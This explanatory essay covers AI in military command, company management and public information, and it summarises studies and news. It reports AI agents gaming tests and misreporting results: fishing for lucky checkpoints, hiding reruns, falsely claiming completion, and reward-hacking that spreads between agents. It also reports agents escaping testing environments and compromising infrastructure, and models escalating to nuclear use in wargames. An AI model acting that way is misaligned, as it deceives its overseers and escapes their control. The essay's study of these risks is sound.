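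In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a full nuclear exchange. Both sides moved at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew this was an accident.

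At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones, for use against military forces) in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight possible concessions, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

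| | Games won, no deadline | Games won, with deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents came to ignore its threats, and it lost every game against them. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game where it faced a known deadline and would lose if it did nothing by then. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted another empty threat, and GPT-5.2's move destroyed Gemini's side.

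These results are weak evidence about real leaders. Payne didn't run the same games with people, so nobody knows how humans would have done. The models were told about a contest for territory, which gave them a reason to press on, and some prompts warned that the opportunity might not come again. They had no generals who might resign or families who would die. Real leaders do make concessions. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. But as Payne notes, the world has had only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, so people may be less restrained than the record suggests.

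The experiment was also small, with a 0% win rate based on four games, and much stronger models have come out since. Deadlines were part of certain scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario's story.

Payne's study is more informative about AI as an adviser. If a deadline can turn a cautious model into an aggressive one, an aide who adds "we have to decide by noon" to a question may get different advice without realising why. Payne also cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that, unlike his, compared models with human experts in an imaginary US-China crisis. In his summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Aggressive advice from a model matters less if the leader has time to consult someone else.

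### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have responded mainly by promising to keep humans in control. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two governments described the result differently.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of the agreement and counted it among the trip's major achievements, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported for Reuters. According to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he said that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

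China gave a more general account, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

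Bessent's wording doesn't define a major military action, so it may not cover a drone attack on a single truck. It also sets no minimum time for a human to review a target. The near miss with the Chinese ship would have fully complied with this wording, since humans made every decision.

The promise about nuclear weapons may be easy to keep, because leaders have little wish to break it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war would soon lose power, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over such decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. But a leader who keeps the decision can still base it on information from AI. In interviews with 32 experts, NTI (2025), a nuclear security non-profit,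 heard the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if new technology makes the information less reliable.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

The term "human control" also doesn't specify how many humans have control. An army of autonomous weapons would be under human control even if it obeyed only one general, or a president who wanted to stay in office illegally.

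Today a president who wants to seize power needs the help of many people. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, some commanders refused orders. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. Officials can also obstruct an order by carrying it out slowly, and large-scale repression needs many staff. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a country of 16 million. AI could let a government read everyone's messages with far fewer employees, which would leave fewer people to object or tell a journalist.

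Replacing officers with AI can make an unlawful order more likely to succeed, because fewer people are in a position to refuse it. As a rough illustration, suppose an order has to pass through ten officers, each with a 20% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the order gets through about 11% of the time. If AI replaces seven of them and always obeys, it gets through about 51% of the time. Real officers influence one another. Fear can make all ten obey, and one public refusal can encourage the rest to refuse, so the 11% figure is probably too low.

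Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, applies this reasoning to whole armies. Militaries depend on obedience, but they leave some room for independent judgement, so a corrupt order from the top doesn't automatically reach every soldier. Automation removes that room, starting at the bottom of the chain of command. In the "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones, which replace pilots who could have hesitated. Next, a lead drone can take an instruction such as "suppress the air defences in that sector" and divide the work among a swarm. If militaries kept automating higher levels of command, a single person would eventually command a fully autonomous force.

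Anyone who gained control of that one position would control the force. The possibilities Torges considers are a foreign hacker, an insider staging a coup, and an AI system whose goals differ from the government's. The risk grows long before the army is fully automated, since it is easier to compromise a handful of commanders or machines than a thousand. He expects militaries to automate even if nobody wants control to be concentrated, because autonomous systems don't tire and rivals will build them too. In the autumn of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI.

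Nuclear weapons already put overwhelming force in a few hands, and Torges borrows three kinds of protection from them:

- Integrity of command means that weapons act only on genuine orders. Cryptographic codes can prove who sent an order.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or machine can reach. It also means avoiding a weakness that all the systems share.
- Soundness of command is a check on the order itself. A second person might have to approve it, or the machines might refuse orders that are clearly illegal.

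Commanders have good reasons to want the first two, which protect their control against hackers and faulty machines. They tend to resist soundness of command because it limits what they can do, and they usually have to agree to it. Legislators could impose it, but the previous section's evidence suggests that legislatures are adopting AI more slowly than executive branches.

Forethought therefore proposes several ways to help outsiders. Congress could use the defence bill it must pass every year to turn American rules on autonomous weapons into law, since they now exist only in a directive that the Defense Department could withdraw. Agencies could keep full logs of how they use AI, and software could flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. Whistleblowers in national security could get a clearer right to talk to Congress. Legislators and judges could get better AI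 tools and training. Researchers at AI companies could jointly refuse to work on certain uses, since their employers can't easily replace them.

Another of its proposals is "law-following AI", which means training government systems to obey the law as well as their instructions. A well-trained AI might refuse every unlawful order, whereas soldiers often carry them out. AI systems also leave records that make them easier to audit. But someone would have to decide which laws apply and how the AI should judge a doubtful case in the middle of a battle. The government being restrained might also control the training. And if all the systems run on one model, a single change could remove the refusal everywhere, whereas a president who wants obedient officers has to replace them one by one.

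Forethought accepts that safeguards may slow adoption, and that protecting a democracy is pointless if a foreign rival then defeats it. The logs and the whistleblower rules seem the easiest safeguards to defend against this concern, because they need not delay any order.

### Gradual disempowerment

Forethought worries mostly about a leader who abuses AI. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. In their view, states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. A government that needs workers to pay taxes and soldiers to fight has to keep both reasonably content, even between elections. If AI does the work and the fighting, the government can tax AI companies instead, and it loses much less when citizens stop cooperating.

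Each decision to replace people with AI can be sensible on its own. A ministry might replace its clerks because AI makes fewer mistakes, and a firm might replace its workers because its competitors have. Losses of human influence can also reinforce one another. People who have lost their wages have less money to support a party or a newspaper, while companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying. Kulveit and his co-authors feared that this process could eventually leave humanity permanently unable to influence its future.

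A common reply is that people would still own and direct the AI, and a faithful AI could warn them that they were losing influence and help them resist. This is a good answer to the idea that nobody would notice the loss. It is less convincing about competition, because a loyal assistant might correctly tell a business owner that keeping human staff would ruin the company. Preventing that would take a law or an agreement among many owners, which AI might help negotiate.

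Critics can also point out that states often treat people well without needing their work. Pensioners are one example, although they vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, while many other oil states are not very accountable to their citizens. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. If that is why it did well, countries should strengthen their checks on power before AI replaces the people who now provide them.

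Others doubt there will be time for a gradual process. If an intelligence explosion comes within a few years, whoever controls the best AI might gain power suddenly, while most people still have their jobs. The full thesis also requires AI that can do most human work, so it mainly concerns the period after transformative AI arrives. A narrower version of the process could begin earlier, in an intelligence agency or a targeting cell where 20 people do the work that 2,000 used to.

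Forethought sees the same dynamic in companies, where needing a large staff has also limited what one person at the top can do. It considers governments the more serious case because they are larger and only they may legitimately use force.

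## AI in company management

Companies could reorganise around AI much faster than governments can, because a chief executive can remove a layer of managers without a new law or a public consultation. Most companies have not done so yet. Many executives report that their firms use AI, but few have noticed any effect on jobs or productivity.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. From December 2025 to May 2026, 17–20% of them used AI, and 20–23% expected to use it within six months, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

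Executives give a much higher figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms and found that 69% of the firms actively used AI. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so the two surveys cover much the same period.

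Part of the gap comes from small firms. In the Census figure, a bakery with four employees counts as much as a supermarket chain with 40,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI that winter, or 32% if each firm counts in proportion to its staff. In August 2026, use still ranged from about a fifth of the smallest employers to more than a third of the largest, according to a dashboard of Census data by Dror Poleg.

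Since 32% is still less than half of 69%, the wording of the questions probably matters too. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), and it now asks about any business function. A factory whose accountant drafts letters with ChatGPT might have answered no in October and yes in December. An executive may count any tool the firm pays for, even if hardly anyone used it this month. Employees can also use AI without telling their managers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

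These figures don't measure how many firms use AI in core decisions, such as what to charge or whom to promote, and that number is probably much lower. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and described adoption as "widespread but shallow", with most firms mainly buying subscriptions. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* roughly measures depth by the share of weekly users who use plugins, which can connect a model to a company's own data and tools. That share was 9% at typical firms, 21% at the leading ones and 95% at OpenAI itself.

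Shallow use would help explain why executives see so little effect. Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

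Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue from AI may take time to arrive, as it did with earlier technologies. But they found that the typical firm had invested little in new equipment, unlike in earlier waves. A firm that has only bought AI subscriptions may not have started to reorganize its work around AI, as factory owners once redesigned their plants around electric power.

### Wider spans and fewer layers

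For management, that redesign might begin with the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. If a firm has 4,096 workers and each manager can supervise eight people, it needs 512 managers for the workers, 64 to manage those managers, eight above them and a chief executive, which makes 585 managers in four layers. If each manager could supervise 16 people, the firm would need 256, then 16, then one, for a total of 273 managers in three layers. Doubling the span removes more than half of the managers, and a report from the shop floor passes through one fewer person to reach the top.

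AI could let each manager supervise more people by reducing the time it takes to know what they are doing. Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week and spends five hours on each of eight subordinates. Two of those hours go to reading reports and chasing updates, and three go to coaching, settling disputes and making decisions. If AI cuts the two hours to 24 minutes, the manager can supervise 11 people, and if it cuts them to nothing, 13. Reaching 16 would also require less coaching. The same limit applies to a decision when AI speeds up only some of its stages.

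When information becomes easier to get, power can shift toward local managers or toward headquarters. In a 2014 study of American and European manufacturers, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that software that gave plant managers better information was associated with more autonomy for them, while intranets, which made it easier to consult headquarters, were associated with less. AI could do both, since a shop manager can ask a model questions that only head office could once answer, and head office can use a model to read every shop's records each night.

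A firm with fewer layers of management also loses people who can tell when a number is wrong. If one model writes a shop's weekly report and another summarises it for the board, the board may receive figures that nobody who has visited the shop has seen.

### An experiment at Procter & Gamble

Much of management is getting specialists from different departments to work together. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether AI could replace some of this collaboration. They gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble a day to develop product ideas for their own business. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. The researchers randomly chose who could use a model based on GPT-4, and experts graded the proposals.

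Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 would lift an average proposal above about 64% of those by people working alone without AI. Individuals with AI also took 16% less time. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference mostly disappeared.

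A manager could reasonably conclude that one person with AI can replace a pair for an ordinary proposal, but pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas ranked in the top tenth. The experiment also covered only proposals. Nobody had to persuade factory staff to make the product, and nobody would be blamed if it failed. Coordinating that kind of work takes up much of a manager's week.

### Block removes its middle managers

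Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, made a much larger change. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that he would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000, arguing that smaller teams with AI tools could do more. He and the investor Roelof Botha then argued in an essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, that companies have layers of managers mainly to pass information up and down, and that AI can now do this. Their plan has no permanent middle management. Specialists do the work, some people take charge of a problem across several teams, and "player-coaches" do their own work while helping others to develop.

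Block had hired heavily during the pandemic, so it might have made many of these cuts without AI. But the case shows how quickly a determined chief executive can act, whereas a ministry would probably spend much longer consulting before it cut 40% of its staff.

### AI developers as the early case

AI companies use AI more than anyone else, so other firms may come to resemble them. But they are unusual because their staff know the tools well, much of their work is code that a computer can test, and they don't pay list prices for their own models.

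Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use its coding agent, Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots*. The article notes that OpenAI both sells Codex and measured its use. The company's average lawyer or recruiter now produces more than 85% of their AI output with Codex, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

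Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. Ending the sessions saves time, but they were presumably also how the teams learned what kept breaking.

In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Much of the running time may need no checking, but researchers complained about "AI slop". Even so, in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically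 have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
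|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. If they have learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents were no better. If they now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the figures understate how much the agents have improved.

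Even a 79% success rate is too low to leave an agent alone for long. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently, the chance that all ten succeed without help is about 9%. In practice, agents can retry and people step in. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% measures something different, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but both suggest that agents have taken over a large share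 of the routine work within a year.

### Research without a clear right answer

Agents do much worse when given a research question instead of a task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers for their main research questions. Each question went to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power and web access. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

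The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the human authors'. But they tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half their budget unused. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. These reviewers found many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

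A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. But two papers are a small sample, and graders who had spent months on a question may have preferred their own approach. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced the work, which is why they recruited some co-authors who did not share it.

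Epoch AI's test measured success more objectively. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slowness, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

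Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still did not match it, so both coming up with an idea and carrying it out were difficult.

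Misleading reports from AI agents seem to be common. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Of the 135 submissions, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that work was complete. A manager who can't trust a subordinate's reports has to check the work itself, which takes up the time that was supposed to go to supervising more subordinates.

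The gap also appears outside research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These results are more consistent with OpenAI's figures than they appear. A task of two to four hours usually comes from a researcher who has already decided what is worth doing and will recognise a good answer. So agents are replacing junior staff faster than they are replacing the people who choose projects. That gap may not last. OpenAI's researchers examined ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Lorica, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year.

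### Cheating that spreads between agents

A firm that runs on many AI agents also faces the problem that agents that behave well alone may not do so in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking is passing a check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the work.

Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

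Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which a program labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

- In the first round, before the record contained anything, 33% cheated. The main cause was one sentence telling them that code that passed the tests would be accepted.
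- Once the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.
- When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it caught all but one of 172 cheats. But 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always with a "rejected" label, cheated anyway.
- On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not.

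Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network cheated on purpose. Over four rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was 12%. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20% if it had no label.

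People behave like this too. To meet sales targets, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. That took years, but agents can copy one another within minutes. A manager may also see nothing wrong. In these experiments, honest code failed a test that dishonest code passed, so a manager watching the pass rate would have seen it improve as cheating spread. For example, a company's sales agents might discover that the software counts an order as complete before the customer has confirmed it. If the agents share a log of successful sales, the trick could reach every region before the first customer complains.

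The results don't mean every group of agents will turn dishonest. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

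For a firm, the most useful finding may be that the timing of checks matters. Vaid recommends that warnings reach the team before any work is accepted, and that the system accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Acceptance should also be reversible. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Starting a new agent for each task might help more. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference (39% cheated with exposure, compared with 32% without). But the new agent lacks much of what the old one had learned.

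### When customers, auditors and regulators can't keep up

Even a company that manages its agents well depends on slower organisations. If a hospital takes a year to test a diagnostic system and the maker releases a new version every six weeks, the maker will be eight versions ahead by the time the hospital approves one. The hospital can then use an old version that the maker would like to stop supporting, or a new one it hasn't tested. Customers have some power, because the maker earns nothing from versions they refuse to buy. A large hospital group could insist on one stable version a year, though a small clinic probably has to accept whatever the maker offers.

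Auditors face a similar delay. METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR did not publish this assessment until 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32.

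More frequent audits would shorten the delay but not remove it, because the auditors' tests also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Auditors could use AI to work faster, but if they use the company's own model, they may share its blind spots.

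Regulators are usually slower still, which widens the adoption gap. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI may have already replaced the system in question by the time the court rules.

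The July shutdown also shows an advantage of fast companies, which can stop their systems overnight as well as change them. But their leaders have to want to stop, and competitors may carry on. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

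Any such rules would have to allow for how quickly a company can rearrange its work. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because of signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power allotted to Astra for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59% the following week. OpenAI says researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A regulator that restricted a single named model might therefore make work on that model safer without slowing the company much.

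## AI in public information

Whether a government restricts an AI company depends partly on what voters believe about AI, and voters increasingly learn about the world through AI. Suppose a government announces that thieves have copied the weights of a powerful model. Someone scrolling through social media sees the story only if a recommendation algorithm, also a kind of AI, predicts that they will stop to look at it. Someone who searches for background may see a summary by a language model above the usual links. A third person asks a chatbot what happened. A fourth finds a post about the theft on X and uses the chatbot Grok as an automated fact-checker, asking it in a public reply whether the post is true.

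AI may also have written the post. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI writes a growing share of social media posts and that political campaigns reportedly use it to hold text conversations with voters. Errors can pass from one system to the next. If an AI-written post names the wrong company, a search summary may repeat the name, and a chatbot may then cite pages that copied the summary.

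### How many people get news from AI

The best figures come from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, which surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 markets every year. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% used AI chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

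Social media feeds reach far more people than AI that answers questions, so the AI that ranks posts probably has more effect on what people know for now. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 54% of people got news weekly from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps.

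Half the public could be using chatbots for news within a few years, or it could take much longer. If the share of people who do so keeps rising by three percentage points a year, it will reach half around 2039. If it keeps growing by the same proportion each year instead, it will pass half by about 2031. Two years of data are not enough to show which pattern the growth is following.

Among people who get news from chatbots, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% look for the latest news and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. Publishers worry that these readers never reach the original article. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search. But only 9% of respondents in the same countries used chatbots for news, so roughly four in nine of those users say they regularly click through, though they may overstate how often they do.

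Only 37% of respondents trust most news most of the time, which the University of Oxford describes as the lowest level since the survey began measuring trust in 2015. Only 20% trust news from chatbots, though the figure is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among people who don't.

Some evidence supports the sceptics. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Newer models may do better. The journalists also didn't grade ordinary news articles by the same rules, so the audit can't show whether someone who switches from a tabloid to a chatbot ends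 up better or worse informed.

### The good, the bad and the ugly

In April 2026, Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* divided AI's possible effects on epistemics into improvement, unintended harm and deliberate disruption.

AI could improve public information by doing analysis at low cost and spreading knowledge beyond the small expert communities that now hold it. A browser could flag misleading passages, trace a claim to its origin, or show how often a politician's past statements were true. In the best case, it would become easier to find out the truth than to lie.

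AI could harm public knowledge without anyone intending it. It could speed up events so much that even people with good tools struggle to follow them. It could also produce huge amounts of plausible but wrong text in fields where nobody can easily check it. People who come to trust an early, flawed assistant might be slow to switch to a better one. Others might spend so much time with their own AI systems that they rarely meet anyone who disagrees, or lose the habit of thinking critically.

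Deliberate disruption includes mass propaganda, surveillance that makes people afraid to voice doubts, and attacks on the institutions that people use to check facts. It can be hard to separate from unintended harm. For example, a company that trains a model to increase profits could make it biased without anyone intending to deceive the public. One reader of the essay added that fake content can be effective without convincing anybody. If there is enough of it, people correctly conclude that they can't tell what is true, and they default to whatever their own side believes.

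AI's hoped-for benefits to public information depend on it becoming good at questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a minister's account of a crisis is misleading, but it still lags on these questions.

### How habits of belief reinforce themselves

Forethought thinks epistemics could become much better or much worse than they have ever been, because improvement and decline both tend to reinforce themselves. People with good information can recognise which new sources and tools are reliable, so they choose better ones and their information improves further. People with bad information tend to choose unreliable ones, which makes their information worse. Cults exploit this when they ask members to cut off friends who question the group, since those friends are the most likely to correct a false belief.

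AI adds two feedback loops of its own. First, models learn from text that earlier models wrote, so a false claim that spreads today can appear in a chatbot's answers next year. Second, early products shape what customers want. If people get used to assistants that flatter them, a company that sells a blunter, more accurate one may lose money.

In the past, two things made it harder to keep a population misinformed. Doing so took many willing helpers, some of whom refused or talked, and people who noticed that they were being deceived found new ways to check what they were told. AI can replace the helpers, just as it can replace soldiers who might refuse an order. It may also change the flow of information faster than people can adapt.

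The share of people's beliefs that are wrong depends on how fast they correct errors as well as how fast new ones appear. Suppose that each year 2 of every 100 beliefs people hold about public affairs become wrong, and that people correct a fifth of their existing errors. The share of wrong beliefs then settles at 10%, where the 2 new errors each year equal the 2 corrections. If people correct only a twentieth of their errors each year, the share settles at 40%. AI could plausibly raise or lower either rate.

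Even in the bad case, the errors in this model eventually stop growing. They keep growing only if they become harder to correct as they accumulate, for instance because the tools used to check them were trained on the same false text. This is the step in Forethought's argument that most needs evidence. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that the same feedback loop can improve knowledge, leave it stable or degrade it, depending on how heavily people rely on AI. Nobody has measured which of these is happening now.

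Forethought also thinks there are limits to how far people can be misled, because they aren't infinitely suggestible and reality eventually contradicts some false beliefs. Some tools inherently favour honest people. For example, it is hard to fake where a quotation came from, whereas a politician can get around a browser that flags crude rhetoric by using subtler language.

### The persuasion experiments of 2025

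The evidence on deliberate persuasion is much better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

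The models moved people by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Storytelling and moral appeals were less effective. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Extra training for persuasion had a larger effect. It made an open model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could use such a model without an AI company's permission.

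The researchers then used another model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, to check 466,769 claims that the models had made. It rated 81% of them as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. A 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

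When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that lies persuade better than the truth. Persuasiveness seems to depend most on the number of claims, and a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments during real campaigns and published them in *Nature*. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, then 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, and randomly assigned each person a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of political advertisements tested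 in earlier elections. The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

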